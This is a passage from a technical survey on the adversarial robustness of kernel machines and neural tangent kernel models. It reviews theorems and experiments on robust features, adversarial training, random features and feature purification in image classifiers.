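| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% | 54.6% → 55.0% |

The gains are small, and adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness.

Singh and colleagues say they also prove that NTK features with large eigenvalues are more robust and are learned earlier. Their defence is based on a different result, which bounds a feature's robustness from below by its correlation with the label on clean data minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty is the same for every projection they compare, so ranking directions by this bound is the same as ranking them by clean correlation and cannot distinguish a useful robust direction from a useful fragile one.

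Changing the data instead of the model can give some robustness. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes how Ilyas and colleagues modified a dataset to contain only robust features, after which ordinary training on it was enough for robust classification. But they made the modified images with an adversarially trained network, so the process still involved adversarial training. The robustness is also limited. When Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on such a version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 78.7% on clean images, 9.6% under the ℓ2 attack and 1.3% under the ℓ∞ attack.

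### Problems with the definition

Ilyas and colleagues define features as functions on the whole data distribution. The eigenvector features also depend on the training sample, because both the eigenvectors and the products v_i·Y are computed from it. In the two-point example, removing one point removes the steep feature. The leading eigenvectors of a large sample usually approximate functions that depend only on the kernel and the distribution, so another sample would give similar ones. Eigenvectors with small or nearly equal eigenvalues can differ greatly between samples. The regularities that Tsilivis and Kempe report are for the first 100 features out of thousands, where this variation is smallest.

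The definition of robustness is also permissive. Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero, even if it is no better than guessing. Suppose half of all inputs are positive, and a feature outputs −1 on a tenth of the inputs, all of them negative, and +1 on the rest. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is useful. If an attacker can reverse every −1 output but none of the +1 outputs, the feature's accuracy falls to 50%. It still counts as robust, although its output no longer reveals anything about the label. Under the correlation-based definition of Ilyas and colleagues, this feature is not robustly useful. The permissive threshold does not affect the measured link between eigenvalues and accuracy under attack, but it may help explain why a predictor built from "robust" features can still be fragile.

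Later work has used kernel eigenvectors for purposes other than robustness. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), for example, aims to interpret networks by checking whether the top eigenvectors of a trained network's own tangent kernel match known features, such as whether a passage of text contains a certain part of speech.

### Learning from mislabelled perturbations

Lazy training may also explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels could classify ordinary images. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analyse a two-class version in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. They train a network f on N inputs x_k with correct labels y_k. They then perturb each input by one gradient step of length ε towards a random target label, and train a new network g on the perturbations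 with those target labels.

The argument is simplest for very wide ReLU networks and a loss under which every example has equal influence throughout training. The neurons that are on for a given input then stay on, and apart from a small remainder left by the starting weights, the gradient of f at x_n points along

Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k

where Φ(x_n, x_k) is the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs. If Φ were constant and the classes equally large, this would be the direction from one class mean to the other. A perturbation that looks like noise is thus a weighted sum of the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

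The wrong labels do no harm because the target label both sets the sign of the perturbation and is the label g learns to associate with it. The two signs cancel, so every example pushes g in roughly the direction that f learned from correct labels. If g trains on whole perturbed images, the original images also contribute, but with random labels their contributions mostly average out as N grows.

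Kumano and colleagues prove that f and g predict the same class for an input z under several conditions:

- The width must be greater than about d²(T_f + T_g)² for the equal-influence loss, where T_f and T_g are the two training times. With d = 784, both times equal to 1, and constants and logarithms ignored, that is about 2.5 million neurons.
- The idealized outputs of both networks at z must be large enough to outweigh the remainders.
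- The two idealized outputs must have the same sign.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the data distribution, but its last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and whether that condition holds depends on the data. Kumano and colleagues show that it holds if z is consistently more similar to the training images of one class than to those of the other.

In their experiments with two Gaussian classes, 100 neurons were enough, and f and g agreed more closely as the dimension d increased. But the task also became easier. Assigning each input to the nearer class mean is 83% accurate at d = 10 and 99.87% accurate at d = 100.

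Their previous paper, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), assumed nearly perpendicular training inputs, unlimited training time and perturbations no longer than about 1/√N of an input's length, where N is the number of training images (0.4% for 60,000 images). It did not assume wide networks or lazy training.

Neither paper shows that the perturbations contain non-robust features. In the simplest case, g learns the direction between the class means, which can be a robust feature. This fits Goh's finding that robust features explain part of the accuracy when the targets are random.

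The same simple case does not explain the harder version of the experiment, in which the original class determines the target, so that with two classes every label is reversed. The images push g in the wrong direction with strength equal to half the distance between the class means, while the perturbations push it in the right direction with strength ε. The new network therefore classifies ordinary images correctly only if ε exceeds that half-distance, which is enough to move the average image of one class past the midpoint. The earlier paper addresses reversed labels only by adding the assumption that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

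## Adversarial training with fixed features

Tsilivis and Kempe gained little robustness by deleting a kernel's fragile features. Adversarial training is an alternative, but in a fixed-feature model it can change only the readout, so the feature map limits how robust the model can become.

### What a small norm guarantees

The norm ‖f‖ of a kernel predictor is the length of the weight vector that it applies to the features φ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

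|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · D(x, x′)

where D(x, x′) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ is the distance moved in feature space. The kernel gives this distance directly, since D² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). A prediction is safe if its margin exceeds ‖f‖ times the largest D that the budget allows.

The table shows how far a perturbation moves the features of four kernels, for inputs of length 1 and kernels scaled so that the features also have length 1:

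| Length of perturbation | Linear | Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²) | Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖) | ReLU tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.080 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

When a perturbation is one tenth as long, it moves the features one tenth as far with the linear and Gaussian kernels, but about a third as far with the other two. In the ReLU case, this happens because a neuron's tangent features jump when the neuron switches on or off. Turning the input by a small angle θ switches a fraction θ/π of the neurons, so D² grows in proportion to θ, and D in proportion to √θ. D divided by the length of the perturbation is therefore unbounded, so the feature map is not Lipschitz. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that the finite-width tangent model is not Lipschitz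 either.

A small norm therefore limits how far a ReLU tangent model's output can move, but not how steeply it can change. In the earlier example of two similar inputs with opposite labels, the linear and ReLU predictors both have norm 14.1, but their slopes are 14 and 67. For the linear kernel, the bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of 0.071, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For the ReLU kernel, the guaranteed radius is 0.008, about half the true distance of 0.015.

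### Why the worst perturbation is hard to find

In linear regression, the change in the output is a linear function of the perturbation, so the dual norm of the weights gives the worst case. A kernel predictor is a sum Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i). With a Gaussian kernel, each term is a peak or trough centred on a training input, and an attacker using gradient ascent on the sum can get stuck at a local maximum well below the worst case.

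The training problem is still convex in f, because the squared error under any one perturbation is convex in f and taking the maximum over perturbations preserves convexity. But even computing the objective for a given f requires solving the attacker's problem. The optimal f may also have no finite form. Ordinary kernel regression needs only one coefficient per training example because its loss depends on f only at the training inputs, whereas the robust loss depends on f throughout a ball around each input.

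### Perturbing the features instead

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* avoids both problems by letting the attacker replace φ(x) with φ(x) + d, for any d of length at most δ. The best d points along the weight vector, so the worst squared error is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

This is at least as large as the worst squared error under input perturbations, provided that every allowed input perturbation moves the features by at most δ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the condition covers ℓ2 perturbations up to

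√((1/γ)·log(2/(2 − δ²)))

The paper's table has δ where it should have δ², which overstates the radius when δ is below 1. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the table's formula gives a radius of 0.23 instead of 0.07.

To minimize the new loss, the algorithm uses the fact that (a + b)² is the minimum of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, reached at η = a/(a + b). Taking a = |e_i|, the error on example i, and b = δ‖f‖ turns the problem into kernel ridge regression with example weights and a penalty λ on ‖f‖²:

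w_i = 1 + δ‖f‖/|e_i|

λ = δ² + δ·(mean of |e_i|)/‖f‖

The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the weights and penalty. A small constant keeps the weights finite when an error reaches zero. Each round takes about n³ operations for n examples, and a few rounds are usually enough. As in linear regression, noisier labels raise the penalty automatically. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, the method attains an error rate that ordinary kernel ridge regression reaches only when its penalty is tuned to the noise level.

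The paper tests the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset about shellfish. The table gives R², the share of the label's variance that a model explains, which is negative for models that do worse than predicting the mean:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
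| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attack, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on feature attacks made the model much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy, until δ reached 0.1. Surprisingly, training on input attacks did little, even though the models were tested against input attacks. Those models score almost the same as ridge regression, which suggests that the optimizer found a poor solution or that the training budget was too small. (The paper gives this budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.) The comparison supports the feature method as a practical algorithm, but it doesn't show that feature attacks are a better training target than properly solved input attacks.

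### Penalizing the input gradient

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that a ball in feature space is often over-conservative. They are criticizing earlier methods for support vector machines, which use the same kind of ball. Most points in the ball are not the features of any input, so the attacker is allowed changes that no real perturbation could produce.

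For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 fits balanced random labels on n nearly perpendicular inputs of length 1. The fitted function's norm is about 1.08√n, so for a small perturbation of length r, the feature bound allows the output to change by up to about 1.52√n·r. The gradient's actual length is only about 0.31√n, so the bound is about five times too large.

Yadav and colleagues work in input space. To first order, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε raises the logistic loss ℓ_i at x_i by at most ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁, because the slope of this loss with respect to the output is never above 1. They therefore minimize

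Σ_i [ℓ_i(f(x_i)) + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

This problem is convex. Its solution again has a finite form because the objective depends only on the values and gradients of f at the training inputs. Each example needs one coefficient for the kernel and d more for its derivatives, for a total of about 47 million in a two-class problem with 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The algorithm alternates between gradient steps on these coefficients and gradient steps on a stored perturbation for each training image, clipping the perturbation to ±ε. The number of coefficients grows with more than two classes. Yadav and colleagues reduce it by restricting the form of the solution, but this makes the problem non-convex.

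The objective bounds the linearized loss, not the true robust loss, so it doesn't guarantee robustness at a fixed perturbation budget. A function can have zero gradient at every training input and still change sign nearby. The method also requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which excludes the Laplacian and ReLU tangent kernels.

Adversarial training made Gaussian kernel classifiers more robust, and the resulting models needed the largest perturbations of any that Yadav and colleagues compared. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the adversarially trained kernel classifier also had the lowest clean accuracy. More surprising is how robust some kernel classifiers were without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 40/255 left these accuracies:

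| Model | Adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | no | 73.4% |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network) | yes | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | yes | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, support vector machine | no | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | no | 12.5% |

The three kernel models differ mainly in their loss and in how Yadav and colleagues tuned them, including the width of the kernel. The choice of a Gaussian kernel alone therefore cannot explain the gap of about 60 points between them. The norm bound does not predict which kernels are robust either. Small perturbations move the features of smoother kernels less, but making the kernel smoother reduced robustness in these experiments. The bound also depends on the norm of the fitted function, which changes with the kernel.

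### When more random features hurt

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculate the exact adversarial risk of adversarially trained random features models. The inputs x are standard Gaussian, and the labels are y = β·x plus noise of variance τ², with ‖β‖ = 1. The model has N random ReLU features, shifted to have mean zero, with first-layer weight vectors of length 1. The sample size n, the dimension d and N grow at fixed ratios, while the attacker's ℓ2 budget ε stays constant. At d = 100, a budget of 1 is 10% of a typical input's length.

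The worst perturbation again has a closed form in this limit. A perturbation of fixed length ε changes the input to a typical neuron by only about 1/√d, so very few neurons switch and the model is nearly linear within that length. The worst error is then |e| + εG, where e is the clean error and G is the length of the input gradient, which is almost the same at nearly every input. The adversarial risk therefore follows the formula for linear regression, with G in place of ‖θ‖.

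To find G and the standard risk, Hassani and Javanmard prove that Gaussian features with the same correlations give the same risk, then apply the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which Javanmard and colleagues also used for linear regression. The predictions closely match simulations with d = 100 and n = 300.

More features let the model represent the target better. Their formula implies that even with unlimited data, the best readout misses 45% of the signal's variance when N = d, 14% when N = 3d and 1.2% when N = 30d. With limited data, however, adding features can increase the adversarial risk:

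- With n = 3d and no noise, the risk for budgets up to 0.5 is lowest at some N above n and rises beyond it. With τ² = 0.5, the same happens for budgets up to 0.05.
- With n = 3d and ε of at least 1, the risk rises to a peak at some N above n and then falls, but it never drops below the risk of predicting zero everywhere.
- With ε = 0.1 and plentiful data, such as n = 100d, the risk rises with N over the whole range they plot in one of their noise settings.

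The result for large budgets is less serious than it looks, because at ε = 1 an attacker can shift the true model's prediction by a full standard deviation of the signal. Even without noise, the best linear predictor would then have an adversarial risk only 10% below that of predicting zero.

These findings are compatible with the universal law of robustness, under which smooth interpolation needs many parameters. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model does not have to interpolate, and a small model can be smooth if it does not fit the noise.

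Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian random features classifiers became steadily more robust as they added features, and so they question the practical relevance of Hassani and Javanmard's theory. But their experiments do not test the theorem, because they used ordinary training with a ridge penalty on images, whereas Hassani and Javanmard study adversarial training without a penalty on a noisy linear target.

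### Can a lazy network be robust?

Adversarial training of a neural network is harder to analyse because the attacker responds to every update. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treat it as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker perturbs the inputs, which defines a new loss, and the learner takes a gradient step on that loss. Near the starting weights, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so each of these losses is almost convex. Standard results on online learning then guarantee that the learner's average loss is not much worse than that of the best fixed weights nearby, whatever the attacker does.

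This guarantee compares the learner with the best robust network near the starting weights. If every network in that region is fragile, adversarial training can converge and still produce a fragile network. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that some function in the tangent kernel's space comes close to the right label throughout the perturbation ball around every training input. They justify the assumption by noting that many kernels are universal, meaning they can approximate any continuous function.

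Not every tangent kernel is universal. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained only in the hidden layer, the infinite-width kernel's function space contains linear functions and even functions but no other odd functions. Even without an attacker, this model cannot classify six points spaced evenly around a circle centred at the origin with alternating labels. Opposite points have opposite labels, so the linear part of f would have to separate the two classes. No linear function can do this, because each point is the sum of its two neighbours, which both have the other label.

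Wang and colleagues suggest, more broadly, that the robust classifier Gao and colleagues assume may not exist. They base this on their proof that a short gradient step flips the output of every lazily trained network in their setting. They add that Gao and colleagues bound only the training loss, but this difference doesn't reconcile the two results, because Wang and colleagues' theorem holds for any distribution of unit-length inputs, including one that picks training examples at random.

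The network's function at initialization matters much more. Gao and colleagues prove that robust networks exist for a two-layer architecture in which each neuron is paired with a copy of opposite sign, so the initial output is zero. This pairing removes the large initial gradient that Wang and colleagues' proof depends on, though they list it among the differences that may be unimportant.

The other decisive assumption limits how large the learned function may become relative to the starting one. Wang and colleagues let each of the m hidden neurons move by up to C₀/√m, where C₀ is constant. Gao and colleagues use a radius R in place of C₀ and let it depend on the data, the perturbations and the target loss.

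Zhang and colleagues use a different scaling, which makes the starting gradient small without paired neurons. They draw the hidden weights with variance 1/m and set the output weights to ±m^(−1/3), so the starting gradient has length of about √(d/2)/m^(1/3). For d = 784 and a million neurons, that is 0.2, compared with 20 in the network of Wang and colleagues. Training may move each neuron by up to R/m^(2/3), which can change the output by up to R at any width. Multiplying the output by m^(1/3) changes no prediction and, apart from the bias terms, gives the network that Wang and colleagues study. Their theorem does not apply, however, because C₀ in the rescaled network is R·m^(1/3), which grows with width.

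With this scaling, Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust network exists near the starting weights and that adversarial training finds one equally good on the attacks used in training. They build it from the function

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x)

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is a perturbed copy of x_i and close to 0 when x is a perturbed copy of another training input. If the inputs have length 1 and lie at least s apart, and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is ρ, then x_i·x is at least 1 − ρ²/2 in the first case and at most 1 − (s − ρ)²/2 in the second. The gap between these values is s(s − 2ρ)/2. A smaller gap requires a steeper polynomial and therefore a wider network.

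The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/loss)^(1/γ), where γ = s(s − 2ρ) and "loss" is the target robust training loss. Gao and colleagues' argument requires a width exponential in d. But the exponent 1/γ can be large. For n = 50,000 images at least s = 0.3 apart, a budget of ρ = 0.05 and a target loss of 0.1, γ is 0.06 and (n/loss)^(1/γ) is about 10⁹⁵. Zhang and colleagues checked 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that nearly all were reasonably far from their nearest neighbours.

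Lazy networks can therefore fit training data robustly if the starting function is small enough and the inputs are well separated. This does not make them robust on new inputs. The construction works for any labels, including random ones, and f* is designed to respond only near training examples. Robust fitting also takes a large model. Gao and colleagues prove that any class of models able to robustly fit every labelling of n separated inputs has a VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) of at least order nd, while ordinary fitting needs a VC dimension of only about n·log n.

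### Robust overfitting in the tangent model

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) use a linearized network to explain robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on new inputs during long adversarial training. They let the attacker follow the gradient of the loss for a search time S, at a rate η_i for training example i, instead of giving it a fixed budget. They also hold the network's input gradient at its starting value, ∇f₀(x_i).

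With the squared error, the attack then multiplies the error on example i by

g_i = exp(η_i S‖∇f₀(x_i)‖²)

Adversarial training becomes ordinary training in which example i has weight g_i. These weights change how quickly the model fits each example, but not where training ends. If the kernel matrix is invertible and the weights stay bounded, every training error goes to zero. The parameters move only along the tangent features of the clean training inputs, and the only exact fit they can reach that way is the one ordinary training finds. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting, because a network that becomes robust early in training loses that robustness as it approaches the ordinary solution. Their algorithm, Adv-NTK, optimizes the effect of these weights directly. They report that it makes infinitely wide networks about as robust as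 adversarially trained finite ones.

The degeneration depends heavily on the attack model. The perturbation's length is proportional to the current error, so the attack disappears as the model fits the labels, unless η_i grows to compensate. An attacker with a fixed budget would keep using all of it. In linear regression, adversarial training with a fixed budget ends at the ordinary exact fit when the budget is below a threshold, but not above it.

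Holding the input gradient at its starting value is also a strong assumption. Fu and Wang argue that a wide network is nearly linear in its weights and should therefore be nearly linear in slightly perturbed inputs, but the first property does not imply the second. Their simplification leaves out the gradient the network develops as it fits the labels. If the network starts from zero output, ∇f₀ is zero and every g_i is 1, so adversarial training is identical to ordinary training. If it starts from random weights and the inputs are high-dimensional and of equal length, ‖∇f₀(x_i)‖ is nearly the same for every example. With equal rates η_i, the attack then only speeds up ordinary training, so any gain in robustness must come from using different rates for different examples.

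## What changes when features are learned

Theorems on tangent models assume that the neural tangent kernel keeps its starting value. In an ordinary deep network the kernel changes as the weights move, and researchers can recompute it at any point in training. With w_t for the weights at time t, this gives the empirical NTK:

Θ_t(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x, w_t)·∇_w f(x′, w_t)

If this kernel changes by more than a scale factor, the features have changed too.

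### How the kernel moves

Tsilivis and Kempe trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with either ordinary or PGD training, and tracked the kernel matrix on one batch of a few hundred images. They measured how far the kernel had rotated between times s and t by

1 − Tr(Θ_s Θ_tᵀ)/(‖Θ_s‖_F ‖Θ_t‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the root of the sum of squared entries. This is one minus the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, so it ignores their scale. If two images each have similarity 1 with themselves, and their similarity to each other falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the distance is 0.19. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the norm ‖Θ_t‖_F and the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that comes from the 20 largest.

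Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. It rotated further with adversarial training, but its rotation and the growth of its norm stopped after a few epochs. With ordinary training, the norm kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues also held a larger share under adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust in their fixed kernels, so they conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and gives them more weight.

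The difference in norm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the kernel's norm, like the input gradient, depends on the scale of the output. Ordinary training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the scale of outputs that are already correct.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the kernels of ResNet-18 networks over 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both ordinary and adversarial training, but the two final kernels differed. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, though much less than at the start. They infer that the kernel from ordinary training is closer to the adversarial one than to the kernel at initialization.

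Their finding that the adversarial kernel had a higher effective rank is compatible with the concentration in the top eigenvalues, although the two seem to conflict. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after they are scaled to sum to 1, and it rises as the eigenvalues become more equal. If one of 500 eigenvalues accounts for 30% of the total and the other 499 share the rest equally, the top 20 account for 99% of the sum of squares, yet the effective rank is about 143. If instead 40 eigenvalues are equal and the other 460 are zero, the top 20 account for only 50% of the sum of squares, and the effective rank is 40. The two papers also used different networks and perturbation budgets.

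*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) argues that earlier work concentrated on the early stage of adversarial training and that the kernel can change throughout. Experiments by Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the later changes matter. They replaced a CIFAR-10 network with its linearization after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, then continued training it adversarially. Training stagnated but did not collapse, and the gap between standard and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they linearized the network.

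### Training on a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues used linearization to separate the learned features from the readout. They trained a network for t epochs, froze its tangent features ∇_w f(x, w_t), discarded its output, and fitted a new readout from zero:

f(x) = ∇_w f(x, w_t)·(w − w_t)

This is also a fixed-feature model, but its feature map depends on the labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For comparison, ordinary PGD training of the whole network reached 81.6% on clean images and 51.8% under attack.

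| Source of the frozen features | Readout trained on | Clean images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | clean images | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random starting weights | attacked images | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| 100 epochs of ordinary training | clean images | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| 100 epochs of ordinary training | attacked images | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | clean images | 79.7% | 55.5% |
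| 100 epochs of adversarial training | attacked images | 81.2% | 57.5% |

Adversarial training on the starting features did no better than guessing among ten classes. With features from an adversarially trained network, a readout trained only on unattacked images was slightly more robust than the full adversarially trained network. The learned features therefore seem to account for much of the robustness.

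After ordinary training, the network itself had no robust accuracy, yet a new readout on its features reached 41.4% robust accuracy when trained normally and 76.2% when trained adversarially. Loo and colleagues attribute the 41.4% to timing. A network's output accumulates over training, and this one had mostly fitted the data by about epoch 30, while its kernel was still fragile. The kernel became more robust later, when little remained to fit. They have no clear explanation for the 76.2%.

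The attack may have failed. Loo and colleagues note that PGD is unproven against models of this kind. ReLU tangent features jump when neurons switch on or off, so the output of a linearized ReLU network can jump too. The input gradient does not include these jumps, so an attack that follows it can miss them. The same problem affects the paper's evidence that freezing is necessary. After 10 epochs of adversarial training, a frozen-feature readout trained on clean images reached 62.1% accuracy under attack, but letting all the weights change during the second stage reduced this to 45.0%. The drop may have occurred because the features became less robust, or because the attack worked better on a network without jumps.

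Loo and colleagues also found that adversarial examples computed from the starting kernel did not transfer to fully trained ResNets. In the wide two-layer networks of Tsilivis and Kempe, by contrast, the kernel attack worked almost as well as an attack on the network itself.

### Small mixtures in the learned features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove that learned features can resist perturbations that defeat a fixed-feature model. Their inputs follow a sparse-coding model:

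x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are perpendicular unit vectors, and ξ is noise. The hidden vector z has about k nonzero entries, with k below √d, and each has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of w*·z, where every entry of w* is of order 1. Real images have some of this structure. Allen-Zhu and Li could reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from about 4% of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network.

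A simplified case without noise shows why sparsity helps. Let d = 1,000,000, let z have 225 nonzero entries of ±1/15, so that x has length 1, and let every entry of w* be 1. A linear classifier adds up the entries of z, and the sum is typically about 1. An attacker who moves x a distance of 0.004, spread evenly across all million directions, changes the sum by 4 and flips virtually every prediction.

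If the classifier sets every entry smaller than 1/30 in absolute value to zero before adding, the attacker can affect only the 225 nonzero entries and can change the sum by at most √225 × 0.004 = 0.06. The original sum has an odd number of terms, each ±1/15, so its absolute value is at least 1/15 ≈ 0.067 and no prediction changes.

A ReLU network can do this thresholding. With u = M_j·x, the pair ReLU(u − b) − ReLU(−u − b) is zero whenever |u| is below b. A network with one such pair for each direction is accurate and robust, but gradient descent on clean data does not find it.

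Allen-Zhu and Li follow training from small random weights. Some neurons happen to start slightly better aligned with one direction M_j than with any other, and they grow towards it. The final weights have almost no correlation with the starting ones, so training is far from lazy. However, each of these neurons also picks up a little of every other direction. Up to scale, it ends up close to

M_j + c·(k/d)·Σ_i w*_i M_i

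where c stands for constants and small factors. Allen-Zhu and Li call the added sum a dense mixture.

The mixture comes from the gradient, which for each example pushes the neurons that respond to it along y·x. Apart from noise, the component of this push along Σ_i w*_i M_i is y(w*·z). It is never negative because y is the sign of w*·z, so the small pushes add up. The directions M_i are perpendicular, so the mixtures do not come from interference between features, as they would under superposition.

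In the example above, let c = 1 and b = 1/30, and let one pair of neurons represent each direction. The mixtures of the 225 active pairs together add about 0.05 to a clean score whose typical size is 0.5. This contribution has the correct sign, so training on clean data does not penalize it. But it raises the length of the input gradient from 15 to 53, so the perturbation needed to flip a typical input shrinks from about 3.3% of the input's length to about 1%.

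For k = d^0.36, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training, even with weight decay and unlimited data, reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy at ℓ2 budgets slightly below 1/√k. If training then continues on one-step adversarial examples, the network becomes robust to every perturbation within such a budget, although the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length. They call this feature purification because adversarial training keeps the learned features and removes the mixtures.

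The theorem relies on a tailored training procedure, in which the biases rise on a fixed schedule and the output weights never change. Experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-34 partly agree with the theorem. For most neurons in a layer, the weights after adversarial training were similar to those after ordinary training, and both differed greatly from the random initial weights. But Allen-Zhu and Li stopped adversarial training as soon as robust accuracy reached its target, because individual neurons could otherwise drift much further. The change was therefore small partly because of when they stopped.

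The experiments also show that a network with robust features can easily lose its robustness when the readout is trained on clean images. Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the early layers of a ResNet at adversarially trained weights and retrained the later layers on clean images, and robust accuracy fell to zero. Loo and colleagues retained robustness after training on clean images, but they had frozen the tangent features of the whole network.

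### A lower bound for the tangent kernel

The linear classifier in the example fails because it cannot filter out small entries. A tangent model has ReLU switches, but each one depends on w_i·x for a random w_i, which mixes all the entries of z. No switch responds to a single entry, and training cannot create one that does.

Allen-Zhu and Li turn this intuition into a lower bound. They take M to be the identity matrix and leave out the noise, so a linear classifier makes no errors on clean data. The tangent model may have any number of neurons up to a fixed power of d, and k is a small power of d that depends on this limit. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 1/k¹⁰⁰, every readout has a robust error of at least about one half, however it is trained, even adversarially. An adversarially trained network of the same type withstands far larger perturbations, of size about 1/k^1.76. The same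 lower bound applies to polynomials of any fixed degree.

The statement gives k as 1/d^c, presumably a misprint for d^c, since k counts nonzero entries. Its feature map also has a minus sign where differentiating the network gives a plus. With the minus sign, the model gives x and −x the same output although their labels are opposite, so its error would be one half even without an attack. The separation is informative only with the plus sign, which appears in the paper's gradient formulas.

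The bound applies to features at random starting weights, not to a kernel frozen after training. Consistent with this, Loo and colleagues found near-chance robust accuracy with starting features but not with trained ones.

### Gradient descent can still choose a fragile network

Wang and colleagues' lazy networks are fragile because of their random starting function, which need not persist outside the lazy regime. Loo and colleagues note that other theoretical limits let the kernel evolve with the data. One is the mean-field limit, which divides the neurons' outputs by the width m instead of √m. For a random two-layer ReLU network with unit-length inputs, the starting gradient then has length √(d/(2m)). At d = 784 and m = 10,000 that is 0.2, compared with 20 under the usual scaling. The length goes to zero as the width grows, so any fragility that remains in the limit must come from training.

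Training can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2022, Vardi and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks on nearly perpendicular data points, and in 2023 Frei and colleagues extended the analysis to clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Once such a network fits its data, gradient descent with very small steps tends towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Both groups proved that all such solutions are fragile, even though a robust network of the same kind exists. In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that the neurons converge to averages of the cluster centres.

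*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this conjecture for one version of the problem. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and the cluster centres μ_j have length √d and are exactly perpendicular. An input is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The network divides its output by the number of neurons, as in the mean-field scaling, and starts from small weights. Gradient descent makes each neuron's weights a nearly equal average of the centres in one class.

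Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, and ignore the noise. Every centre has length 100, and any two are 141 apart. One neuron's weights are the sum of the positive centres μ_j, another's are the sum of the negative centres, and the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. At a positive centre, the positive neuron outputs 10,000 and the negative neuron outputs 0. From any positive centre, the same step of length 10, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones, lowers the positive neuron's output to 5,000 and raises the negative neuron's to 5,000, which puts the input on the decision boundary.

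This happens because the class means are closer together than the clusters are. The mean of 50 perpendicular centres is a short vector, so the two class means are only 20 apart, and the network's boundary lies halfway between them.

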